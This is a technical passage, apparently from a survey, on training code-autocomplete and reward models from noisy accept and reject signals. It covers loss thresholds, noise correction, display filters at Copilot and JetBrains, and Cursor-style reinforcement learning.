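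They tested both losses with three recommenders on the news clicks, Amazon book purchases and Yelp reviews. Averaged over the datasets, the truncated loss improved the recommenders' scores by 5% to 13%, and the reweighted loss by 2% to 14%. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a longer follow-up, reported gains of 5% to 16% for the truncated loss and 2% to 9% for the reweighted loss. It also revised the news results for NeuMF, which had gained the most from the truncated loss on that dataset. In the revised results, NeuMF scored much better with ordinary training than before, and the truncated loss brought no clear gain. The news data were the noisiest of the three, with 59% of clicks counted as false, compared with 7% of the book purchases.

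To use a loss threshold for false rejections, the engineer has to reverse it and discard silent rejections of high-scoring suggestions. For example, a threshold of τ = 1.61 discards any silent rejection of a suggestion scored above 0.8. The table compares the resulting gradient with those of the other methods. A positive gradient lowers the score.

| Loss on a silent rejection | Gradient at s = 0.1 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.9 |
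|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Weight of 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Soft target of 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Bounded, k = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Hinge, margin of 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated above 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

The reversed method is harder to apply because the doubtful labels make up 76% of the data in the completion example. A recommender draws its negatives at random from items the user never clicked. The user would probably not want most of those items, so they give the model a fairly dependable contrast for spotting bad clicks.

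The loss on a silent rejection also depends only on the score, so it is the same whether a programmer overlooked the suggestion or read and refused it. If c is 0.6 and the model predicts acceptance accurately, programmers wanted 29% of the silently rejected suggestions scored 0.3 and 67% of those scored 0.5. Discarding the rejections scored 0.5 removes two false rejections for every correct one.

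### When the model confirms its own mistakes

The main objection to loss thresholds is that a surprising label may be correct, and may be the one that would improve the model most. Suppose the programmer needs `count--` and the editor suggests `count++`. The suggestion closely resembles code that people accept, so the model might score it at 0.85. With a loss threshold equivalent to a score of 0.8, training ignores every silent rejection of the suggestion, so the mistake isn't corrected.

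The mistake can also grow, because the only labels left above the threshold are accepts and explicit rejections. If nobody presses Escape, even a suggestion that users accept 10% of the time will move towards a score of 1 once it has crossed the threshold. Two suggestions with the same acceptance rate can end up with very different scores because one started higher.

Wang, Feng and colleagues measured how many good labels their method discarded. On the book data, it removed nearly half of the false purchases, but only about 10% of the purchases it removed were false, twice the rate for random discarding. In the follow-up, they argue that difficult examples in noisy data are more likely to confuse a model than to help it, and they report that recommendations improved despite the lost data. That improvement is good evidence for discarding doubtful labels in book data, where a reader's other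 purchases may reveal the same tastes. It is weaker evidence for code, where there may be no other example to show the model that a particular line is wrong.

Discarding nothing at first and capping discards later both limit the damage. In the worked example, a 10% cap would discard 76 of the 760 silent rejections. If false rejections were twice as common among those 76 as in a random sample, the ratio found in the book data, the method would remove 32 false rejections and 44 correct ones. The average label would rise only from 0.24 to 0.26, so a cautious cap does little to correct the overall level of the scores.

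A better initial model also helps. Wang, Feng and colleagues first trained a recommender on purchases with good ratings, then applied the truncated loss to all purchases. The table gives Recall@50, the share of a user's held-out books that appeared among the top 50 recommendations.

| Training method, Amazon books | Recall@50 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0609 |
| Weighting negatives with the help of ratings | 0.0615 |
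| Warm-up on good ratings, then ordinary | 0.0611 |
| Truncated loss | 0.0707 |
| Warm-up, then truncated loss | 0.0737 |

The warm-up barely helped on its own, but it made the truncated loss more effective, presumably because the model could better recognise bad purchases by the time discarding began.

An autocomplete team could warm up its model on audited suggestions or on artificial examples. Pappu and colleagues trained a reward model on single labelled completions built from public code, without using any accepts or rejections. Positive examples paired a piece of code with a random segment of the same file, and negative examples paired it with a segment from a different file. The negative labels are nearly always correct, but the examples are easy, since code from an unrelated file rarely fits. They would teach a model to recognise relevant code but not to distinguish `count++` from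 `count--`.

The engineer also needs clean labels to choose the settings. A validation set of raw logs measures how well the model predicts acceptance, so it will tend to favour a weight of 1, a soft target of 0 and no discards, however many rejections are false. A few hundred suggestions that programmers reviewed at the end of a session are a better guide than millions of raw log entries.

### Noisy labels in reward models

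In 2026, researchers applied similar ideas to reward models for chatbots. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, propose SelectiveRM, which decides what to discard by comparing each label with the model's predictions for similar answers. It pairs labels with predictions. The cost of pairing the label rᵢ on answer i with the score sⱼ of answer j is

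$$C_{ij}=\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,s_j)$$

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are lists of numbers that represent the two answers, so the first term is small when the answers are alike. The second term is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy.

The program pairs a fraction κ of the labels with predictions in the way that minimizes its objective, and leaves the rest out of that training step. A label can be split among several predictions. If Tᵢⱼ is the amount of label i assigned to prediction j, the training loss is the sum of Tᵢⱼ ℓ(rᵢ, sⱼ). A silent rejection therefore contributes a gradient of Tᵢⱼsⱼ to each prediction it is paired with, and none if it is left out. The best κ was roughly 1 minus the share of wrong labels.

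To test the method, the researchers flipped labels in three datasets of rated chatbot answers. On HelpSteer, R² rose from 0.09 with ordinary training to 0.31 with the method, compared with 0.275 for the best rival method. A version that ignored the similarity between answers still reached 0.28, so most of the gain came from leaving labels out.

SelectiveRM assumes that a correct label is more likely than a wrong one to match the labels on similar answers. The paper acknowledges that systematic errors could break this assumption, and the errors in silent rejections are systematic. Suppose all 1,000 suggestions in the worked example are alike. The log contains 160 wrong labels, so the engineer sets κ to 0.84. Accepts are the hardest labels to match because they are the minority. The method would discard 160 accepts, keep every silent rejection, and lower the average label from 0.24 to 0.10.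 An engineer should therefore allow it to discard only silent rejections.

The value of κ is also hard to set without clean labels. Pan and colleagues used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets, and the flagged share ranged from 1.4% to 48%. The 48% figure may partly reflect how hard the answers are to judge, since a label can look suspicious without being wrong.

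*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, sets aside 5% of each dataset with its correct labels and uses these to train a small network. For each answer, the network estimates the chance that it was logged as bad if it was good, and the chance that it was logged as good if it was bad. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on similar answers. The estimates then go into an exact noise correction of the kind described earlier. The table gives R² for this method and three that use no clean labels. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other.

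| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Selecting examples by loss alone helped only a little. SelectiveRM did much better, and clean labels added another 0.03 to 0.06. When the researchers gave CleanRM one error rate for all answers instead of a separate estimate for each, its R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.100. CleanRM did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any dataset, so its lead depends on the measure.

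The label errors in these experiments were also artificial. CleanRM's errors came from another model's scores, so they depended on how good an answer looked, not on whether a busy person had read it. The tests that varied the error rate went up to 20%, but in the worked example 40% of the suggestions users want are labeled 0.

### Turning viewing time and retention into labels

A label threshold sorts each event into accept, reject or discard before training begins. Discarding an event is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. The advantage over a loss threshold is that the sorting depends on what the user did, so training can't reinforce the model's mistakes through the choice of labels.

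Viewing time shows how well this could work. Suppose c is 0.6 because users overlook 40% of suggestions and accept every wanted one they read. Discarding exactly the 400 overlooked suggestions from the 1,000 in the worked example would leave 240 accepts out of 600, which gives the true preference of 0.4. A realistic threshold would make mistakes. If it discarded 70% of the overlooked suggestions and 10% of the silent rejections that users had read, the average label would be 0.35 and 11% of the remaining silent rejections would be false.

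Engineers can sort accepts in the same way, by how much of the suggestion the user keeps. They might label an accepted suggestion 1 if at least two-thirds of it survives for two minutes and 0 if the user has deleted it all, and discard anything in between. Judging by Ziegler and colleagues' retention figures, a rule like this would keep about 192 of the 240 accepts. Discarding the other 48 but keeping every silent rejection would lower the average label from 0.24 to 0.20, further from the true preference, so silent rejections need to be filtered just as strictly.

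The cut-offs also affect how well a method appears to perform. Wang, Feng and colleagues used the 10-second rule to remove false clicks from their test data, so their news results measure how well the recommender predicts clicks that last at least 10 seconds. Under this rule, a reader who leaves sooner because the headline and one paragraph were enough counts as dissatisfied.

Viewing time has a further problem in autocomplete, because the user's response ends it. Suppose an editor suggests a closing bracket 1,000 times, and programmers always respond within half a second, accepting it 300 times and typing something else 700 times. A rule that discards silent rejections made in under half a second would remove all 700, and the model would learn that programmers always accept the bracket. Applying the rule to accepts as well would remove all 1,000 examples from the training data. A measurement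 taken before the suggestion appears, such as the programmer's typing speed, is safer because the response can't affect it.

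## Using predicted acceptance to decide when to show a suggestion

If a second model predicts that the programmer will ignore the language model's suggestion, the editor can hide it or skip generating it. The corrections in the previous sections are meant to recover the true preference q(x). For deciding whether to show a suggestion, the raw accept probability p(x) may be more useful, because a suggestion that nobody accepts takes time to read and usually saves none.

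### When a suggestion saves time

Mozannar and colleagues propose showing a suggestion only if the programmer will finish sooner with it than without it. Their formula uses four average times:

- V, the time the programmer spends checking the suggestion
- d, the delay while they wait for it
- E, the time they spend editing it if they accept it
- W, the time they spend writing the code themselves if they reject it

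With the suggestion, the programmer spends V + d, then E with probability p or W with probability 1 − p. Without it, they just write the code. If a rejected suggestion gives them no help, that also takes W, so the suggestion saves on average

$$W-\big[V+d+pE+(1-p)W\big]=p\,(W-E)-(V+d)$$

The saving is positive when

$$p>\frac{V+d}{W-E}$$

The right-hand side is the display threshold. Suppose checking takes 3 seconds, the delay is 0.5 seconds, writing takes 20 seconds and editing takes 6. The threshold is then (3 + 0.5)/(20 − 6), or 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance saves 2.1 seconds on average, and one with a 10% chance wastes 2.1 seconds.

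The derivation assumes that the programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion, that editing an accepted suggestion is quicker than writing the code, and that a rejected suggestion doesn't help. The third assumption is the weakest, since a rejected suggestion can still remind the programmer of a function name. If reading a rejected suggestion cuts the writing time from 20 seconds to 18, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

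The threshold also differs between suggestions. Suppose the one-line completion from the earlier example takes 1 second to check, 5 to write and 1 to edit, while the ten-line function takes 9, 90 and 20. With the same half-second delay, the threshold is 0.375 for the line and 0.136 for the function. Programmers accept the line 40% of the time and the function 28% of the time, so showing the line saves 0.1 seconds on average and showing the function saves 10.1. A single threshold of 0.3 would show the line and hide the function.

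Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to set a separate threshold for each suggestion. Their best model of checking time had an R² of 0.13, little better than always guessing the median. So they predicted only p and compared it with a constant. If the constant is lower than every suggestion's own threshold, the editor hides only suggestions that would waste time, but it may hide very few.

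The formula also leaves out the time lost to broken concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions while fixing bugs, and longer during design work. If a suggestion had a 1% chance of making someone lose 10 minutes, the expected loss would be 6 seconds, which would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.68. Grey text is probably much less disruptive than that, but even a small chance of a long interruption matters.

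### Copilot's two-stage filter

Mozannar and colleagues designed a filter for the August 2022 version of Copilot. It works in two stages, so that Copilot can sometimes avoid generating a suggestion:

1. When the programmer pauses, a first model estimates p from the code and recent behaviour. Thirty rejections in a row, for example, make another one likely.
2. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the filter decides immediately. A decision to hide means that Copilot generates nothing.
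3. Otherwise, Copilot generates a suggestion. A second model estimates p again, now using the suggestion's text, its length and Copilot's confidence in it, and the editor shows the suggestion if p exceeds a display threshold.

The researchers chose the thresholds to hide as many suggestions as possible while keeping the share of mistakes below a set limit. The second model, which used information about the suggestion, ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 78% of the time, compared with 63% for a model without that information.

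They tested the filter on part of their logs from 535 Microsoft programmers. At one setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It would also have prevented Copilot from generating 12.9% of the suggestions in the first place. Programmers accepted only 22.5% of the test suggestions, so hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time.

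Out of 1,000 suggestions, this setting hides 253, including about 13 of the 225 that users would accept. A stricter setting hides 529, including about 46 of those 225, or a fifth. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the stricter setting would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. Part of the overestimate comes from an error in their formula, which subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6% of all suggestions. Correcting it gives a rate of 38%.

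A test on old logs can't show how programmers would behave with fewer suggestions, or whether they would work faster. GitHub put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot in early 2023, and Mozannar and colleagues published the full method at the AAAI conference in March 2024.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a newer Copilot model that can itself return an empty answer when no edit seems worth showing. Microsoft also tested a simple editor rule that stops suggestions from reappearing after the programmer has ignored them. With the model unchanged, the rule cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%. A new model and its accompanying editor changes cut them by 10.1%, but that reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

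Part of the 22.4% is automatic, since nobody can dismiss a suggestion that doesn't reappear. The rule also treats a silent rejection as final, so a programmer who overlooked a good suggestion may not get a second chance to see it.

### JetBrains' trigger and filter

JetBrains also uses two models: a trigger that decides whether to request a completion, and a filter that decides whether to show it. De Moor and colleagues (2026) built both from many small decision trees. The trigger uses 120 measurements, such as typing speed, and the filter uses those plus a few hundred more about the completion and the context.

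Ignored suggestions and those dismissed with Escape get the same training label, so the filter learns to hide completions that people ignore, even if those completions don't annoy them. The cancel rate, by contrast, counts only explicit cancellations.

The researchers tested the models on users in randomised comparisons. The table shows the relative changes, where "n.s." means not statistically significant.

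| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Accept rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −35.0% (n.s.) | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) | −2.4% |

The filter clearly raised the accept rate, but it may have reduced the amount of code that programmers got from completions. None of the three falls was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to reliably detect a fall of this size, and tests on logged data had also predicted one. De Moor and colleagues treat the fall as a real drawback. The much larger trigger test found a significant fall of 2.4%.

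The filter is worthwhile only if people would have read enough of the ignored completions it hides. Suppose an editor shows 1,000 completions and users accept 310. If a filter raises the accept rate by 47.6% and reduces accepts by 13.9%, as the Kotlin figures suggest, the editor shows about 583 completions and users accept 267. That is 43 fewer accepts and 374 fewer rejections. With the times from the first example, each lost accept wastes 10.5 seconds, and each avoided rejection saves 3.5 seconds if the user would have stopped to read it. The filter therefore saves time overall only if users would have stopped for more than 129 of the 374.

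Some of the improvement may come from fixed rules that ran alongside the filter. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes such rules for an earlier JetBrains product, which hides code with errors such as references to nonexistent names. Hiding this code lost only 1% of valuable suggestions. Such a rule needs no accept or reject labels, so false rejections can't affect it.

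JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) reported a better result for an earlier filter. The accept rate rose by about 50%, explicit cancellations fell by about 40%, and the share of completed code stayed steady. The filter was trained with loss shaping, which gave extra weight to explicit accepts and cancellations, and less weight to accepted suggestions the more the user edited them. JetBrains did not report a comparison with equal weights, so the contribution of the weighting is unknown.

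### Deciding before a suggestion exists

A filter that runs before generation saves computation as well as the programmer's attention. It has to predict acceptance from the code and the programmer's behaviour, because there is no suggestion to evaluate yet.

In their 2024 smart-invocation study, de Moor and colleagues started from a small language model trained on code and gave it both the text on either side of the cursor and behavioural measurements such as the time since the last completion. On held-out data, this model recognised 71% of the automatic completions that users would reject, compared with 1.4% for a simple model that used only the behavioural measurements.

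They then tested several filters with 34 developers over two weeks. The combined model blocked 34.4% of requests, and developers accepted 1.44% of the completions that got through, compared with 1.42% with no filter. A simple model resembling Copilot's original filter did worse, at 0.62%. Blocking a third of requests at random would also leave the acceptance rate about the same, so these figures don't show that the combined model chose good moments. However, the completions developers accepted with the combined model were more similar to the code in the file 30 seconds later than those they accepted with no filter (0.82 against 0.76 on a similarity score).

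*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* reports a much larger gain from a filter that uses only developer behaviour. The filter blocks a request if the predicted accept probability is 0.1 or lower. On held-out data, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions developers rejected and 3.5% of those they accepted. After deployment, it blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and the accept rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

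The filter can't explain all of that rise. If it had blocked 35% of requests without losing any accepts, the rate would have risen only to 28.4%. Accepts per request, including blocked requests, also rose from 18.4% to 22.2%, and blocking requests can't directly create accepts. The study compared two periods with nine regular users, so their tasks or habits may have changed. They may also have paid more attention to suggestions when they saw fewer of them.

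### Predicting from the developer's history

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* trained a small neural network on about 66,000 interactions from 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. The network predicted accepts and rejections in the latest fifth of the data with 97.3% accuracy. Developers accepted only about 10% of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been about 90% accurate. The network identified 86% of the accepted suggestions, and 86% of the accepts it predicted were correct.

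None of the network's 12 inputs describes the suggestion itself. Most are averages over the previous seven days for the developer or project, such as the developer's past accept ratio. The only input about the current moment is the version of the editing software. If the editor had two suggestions for the same developer at the same moment, the network would give them the same score, however different they were.

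The software version was the most important input. Removing it lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to about the level of always predicting rejection. The company would not disclose which language model produced the suggestions, so the version stands in for it. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions, perhaps because the model's training data had become outdated. If the company released a better model, the filter might continue to hide its suggestions because it had learned to associate newer versions with rejection.

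The past accept ratio was the next most important, at 6.5 points. It may reflect taste, the difficulty of the work, or a habit of typing without looking at suggestions. Using it helps an editor avoid interrupting people who rarely accept anything, but a developer who accepts few suggestions one week will see fewer afterwards, even if the next ones would have been useful.

The network's scores are not acceptance probabilities either, because its loss gives accepts and rejections equal total weight. When users accept one suggestion in ten, this weighting multiplies the predicted odds of acceptance by about nine, so a suggestion with a true acceptance probability of 0.25 would score 0.75. An engineer has to convert the scores back to probabilities before applying the time-saving formula.

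### Should a display filter correct for overlooked suggestions?

Suppose half of the programmers who want a suggestion notice and accept it, so c is 0.5. A display threshold of 0.25 on p then requires

$$q>\frac{0.25}{0.5}=0.5$$

The editor shows the suggestion only if more than half of programmers would want it. If c were below 0.25, the editor would never show a suggestion, even one that every programmer wanted.

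The argument for using p without correction is that people save time only when they accept a suggestion. If q = 0.4 and c = 0.5, p is 0.2, and with the times from the first example, showing the suggestion wastes 0.7 seconds on average. A corrected model would output 0.4, which gives a predicted saving of 2.1 seconds, so the system would show the suggestion.

This argument depends on the assumption that programmers spend an average of 3 seconds checking each suggestion, including the ones they overlook. If the half who overlook it spend no time on it, the average falls to 1.5 seconds and the threshold to 2/14, or 0.14. Showing the same suggestion then saves 0.8 seconds, but the old threshold of 0.25 would hide it. The remedy is to average checking time over everyone who was shown the suggestion, as the formula requires, and to keep using the uncorrected p.

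A stronger objection to hiding low-scoring suggestions is that the editor could delay them instead. A low predicted probability of acceptance may reflect a bad suggestion or bad timing, and waiting can fix bad timing. Al Awad and colleagues adjusted the delay once a minute according to the recent accept rate, between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds while someone was writing code and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds while they were debugging. The accept rate was 18.6%, compared with 15.4% for a fixed delay, and blind rejections fell to 0.36% of suggestions, though other changes between the phases may have contributed.

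The predicted probability of acceptance, p, is the wrong measure of a suggestion's quality. In Mozannar and colleagues' model, single brackets were among the suggestions with the highest predicted chance of rejection, and the researchers suspect that they were too small to notice. Hiding such a bracket does little harm, but training a language model on the same score would teach it that the bracket was wrong. Choosing the suggestion with the highest p can also favour short fragments over complete answers.

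### Hidden suggestions produce no labels

Once a filter is running, the log contains no responses to the suggestions the filter hides, so the next filter learns from a sample that the previous one selected. Suppose an early language model writes poor ten-line functions, and the filter learns to hide them. If a later model writes good ones, the filter still hides them, and the log contains no accepts that could correct the filter.

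The selection can also distort predictions for suggestions that the editor does show. Suppose programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time after a pause and 10% of the time while typing, and the two situations are equally common, so the overall accept rate is 25%. If the old filter hides the suggestion during typing, the accept rate in the log is 40%. A new filter that doesn't measure typing speed would predict 40% in both situations. If it replaced the old filter, the editor would start interrupting people while they typed.

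Adding typing speed as an input to the new filter would prevent that error, because the filter could learn the 40% rate for pauses. But it would have no examples from typing, so its predictions for typing would still be guesses.

JetBrains deals with this by switching off the existing models to collect training data. De Moor and colleagues say that this seriously harms the user experience, so they have much less training data for the filter than for the trigger. That may be why letting the trigger make more of the decisions worked better for PHP at some settings, even though the filter has more information. The researchers also left the filter on for both groups in the trigger test, because removing it would have affected too many users.

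Switching off a filter may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People who see many poor suggestions may stop looking at them, which lowers c for the good ones too. Filtering did change users' behaviour in the trigger test. The threshold should have prevented about 20% of completions, but completions per user fell by only 13.8% because users created more opportunities for them.

Some products can obtain labels without displaying suggestions. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) studies a chat assistant that predicts what change a user will request next. The label for each list of five predictions is whether any of them matches the user's actual request, so old conversations supply labels for predictions that nobody saw. For the best model, a display threshold set to pass 20% of development examples raised the share of displayed lists containing a match from 47% to 62%. The assistant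 showed 72% fewer lists and kept 37% of the matches.

An autocomplete engineer could compare suggestions the system didn't show with what the programmer typed next, but even a close match doesn't mean the programmer would have noticed the suggestion.

Showing a small, randomly chosen share of the suggestions that the filter would hide gives more direct evidence. If the share is 5%, inverse-propensity weighting gives each of those examples a weight of 20. The engineer knows the display probability exactly because the program sets it.

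At its milder setting, the Copilot filter would hide 25,300 of every 100,000 suggestions. If a random 1 in 20 of these were shown anyway, programmers would see about 1,265 and accept about 67. Multiplying 67 by 20 gives an estimate of 1,340 accepts lost to full filtering. Programmers would also reject about 1,200 of the extra suggestions, compared with about 24,000 if the engineer switched the filter off. If the filter runs before generation, the language model would also have to write the extra suggestions.

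The estimate would be accurate to within about a quarter, which is enough to detect a filter that has become much too strict. Reliable figures for one language or one kind of suggestion would need far more data, since each may supply only a handful of accepts. Random display also can't identify false rejections, because the log still doesn't record whether a programmer who ignored one of the 1,265 suggestions had read it.

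## Training the suggestion model directly on accepts and rejections

A filter can only hide bad suggestions. To get better ones, a company can train the language model itself on accepts and rejections, so that it produces more of what users accept. One way is to train a reward model first. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta trained one to predict whether a chat reply would get a "Love" reaction, then trained the chatbot on those predictions. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor instead used each accept or rejection directly as the reward. This avoids errors from a reward model, but any correction for false rejections has to be built into the reward itself.

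### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that chooses actions. Here an action is either a particular suggestion or showing nothing. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the model chooses action a in situation h, meaning the code around the cursor and the recent edits. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, R for the reward an action earns, and J for the average reward. Then

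$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\big]$$

The left side is the change in the parameters that raises the average reward fastest. On the right, the gradient of log π is the change that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by R makes that change larger for a larger reward and reverses it for a negative one. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over many situations and the actions the model chose in them. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) gives a longer version for recommenders that take a series of actions.

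The formula needs only the reward, so nobody has to model how the programmer decided. But the reward applies to the whole suggestion. If a programmer rejects `return total / len(values)` because the ending is wrong, the update also makes `return total` less likely. Accepted suggestions with the same beginning can offset this, but only over many examples.

Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* reports that a similar problem made its Qoder NEXT model too cautious. The model proposes a series of edits, and early training penalised correct edits along with the wrong one. The company's revised method compares accepted and rejected series for the same code and penalises only the first edit that differs.

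### Cursor's reward

Jackson and colleagues give a simplified example in which the model should show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accept earns 0.75, a rejection earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with accept probability p therefore earns on average

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so training makes the model more likely to show it. A suggestion with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15, so training shifts the model towards showing nothing. The model doesn't have to output the probability of acceptance for this to work.

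This works only if showing nothing is an available action. If the model always had to show something, rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 would be equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The 25% threshold would have no effect, and the model would learn to show its best guess even when that guess had only a 5% chance of being accepted. Jackson and colleagues point out that sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict what the user will do next.

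Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The company has not published the formula.

### Why old data misleads the model

The policy gradient averages over actions chosen by the current model, but after an update, the existing log contains an older model's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy showed the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best item once in 55. A new policy trained on that data chose each item in proportion to its value times its old frequency. It therefore chose the items worth 5 and 6 points most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5% of the time.

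The standard correction multiplies each reward by the ratio of the new model's probability of the action to the old model's. In the simulation, this recovered the best item. It is less reliable for long suggestions, because the ratio for a whole suggestion is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model is 10% more likely to choose each of 20 tokens, the example gets a weight of 6.7, and a few such examples can dominate an update.

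Cursor avoids most of this by collecting fresh data. It needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and gather the data for the next training step. Cursor handles about 33 million requests in two hours, though only some lead to a suggestion. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that such training is noisy even with fresh data and needs large batches. A product with few users would struggle to copy this approach.

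### Cursor's results

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, every 300 accepts and 700 rejections became 303 accepts and 487 rejections.

A separate filter might have done as well. The milder setting of Mozannar and colleagues' Copilot filter would have hidden 25% of suggestions and raised the accept rate by about 26%. Those figures come from old logs of a different product, but Cursor's post doesn't compare its model with a separate filter. The post also leaves out the original accept rate, the number of users in the test and the margin of error. It doesn't explain how Cursor logs a suggestion that the user types out by hand, or report how much accepted code survives.

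### Charging for the user's time

Cursor's example starts from a target accept rate. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, start from typing speed. Their unit of reward is the time it takes to write one character. For a suggestion of L characters, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{nothing shown}\\ (1-\alpha)L-\beta & \text{accepted}\\ -\alpha L-\beta & \text{ignored}\end{cases}$$

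Here α is the penalty for reading each character and β is the penalty for looking at the suggestion. The researchers estimated that, on a device that reads handwriting from muscle signals, writing a character takes 521 milliseconds, reading one takes 40 and the eye movements take 60. Dividing by the writing time makes α about 0.08 and β about 0.12. The average reward is positive when p exceeds α + β/L, which is 10% for a five-character suggestion. This reward penalizes an ignored paragraph more than an ignored word, whereas Cursor's simplified reward penalizes both equally.

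The researchers also asked whether a system should look ahead. Suppose the user has typed "th" and the word is equally likely to be "this" or "they". With α raised to 0.4, guessing immediately scores 0.08 on average, so a short-sighted system would guess. Waiting one letter reveals the word and scores 0.48, while guessing now and suggesting again if wrong scores 0.33, so a system that looks ahead would wait. With the original α of 0.08, reading a suggestion takes so little effort that guessing immediately is better. In a test with 500 words, the two kinds of system disagreed in at most about 2% of situations.

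Reinforcement learning brought little benefit in simulations. The best learned system had an average total reward of 9.37, compared with 9.27 for a rule that showed the top suggestion whenever the language model's confidence was above 0.3. The difference was within the margin of error. The simulated user accepted every correct suggestion, so c was 1 and the simulations did not cover false rejections.

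Nine people then typed 42 sentences on a keyboard, with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and an incorrect one by about 50, and longer suggestions did not cause longer delays. When Chitnis and colleagues included these delays in the reward, the best rule was to show every suggestion. They note that people do not like constant suggestions, so users must care about something besides typing speed.

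That calculation divides keyboard delays by handwriting times. Even at 200 milliseconds a keystroke, a wrong suggestion would delay the user by only a quarter of the time a keystroke takes. A bigger limitation is that participants were copying sentences and only had to recognise the next word, whereas programmers in the 2022 Copilot study took seconds to check code. How bad an unwanted code suggestion is, as in Cursor's 25%, is therefore largely a judgement about distraction.

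### Live users or a model as judge

RLinf, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, has a public reproduction of Cursor's approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified assistant reports an accept when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The average student in Hutchison and colleagues' course took more than ten seconds to respond, so this rule would record many rejections too early.

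The developers did not have enough users to test the system, so their published results use the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 as a judge. It scored completions from 0 to 10 on 1,000 Python examples. Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same judge apparently also supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The results don't show that ten-second rejections make good rewards. The current instructions, RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, include options for both live feedback and a simulated judge.

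GitHub also uses a judge to train the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions. It first trained the model on pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. Pull requests contain finished code but few of the steps that led to it, and the model tended not to edit unfinished lines. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, the judge, a large reasoning model, grades each suggested edit, partly on how easy the change is to read on screen.

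Users' responses help GitHub choose which version to release. None of the nearly thirty candidates tested over the summer of 2025 replaced the model released in May. The November version showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate and a 25.6% lower hide rate. Given the first two changes, total accepts probably fell by about 4%.

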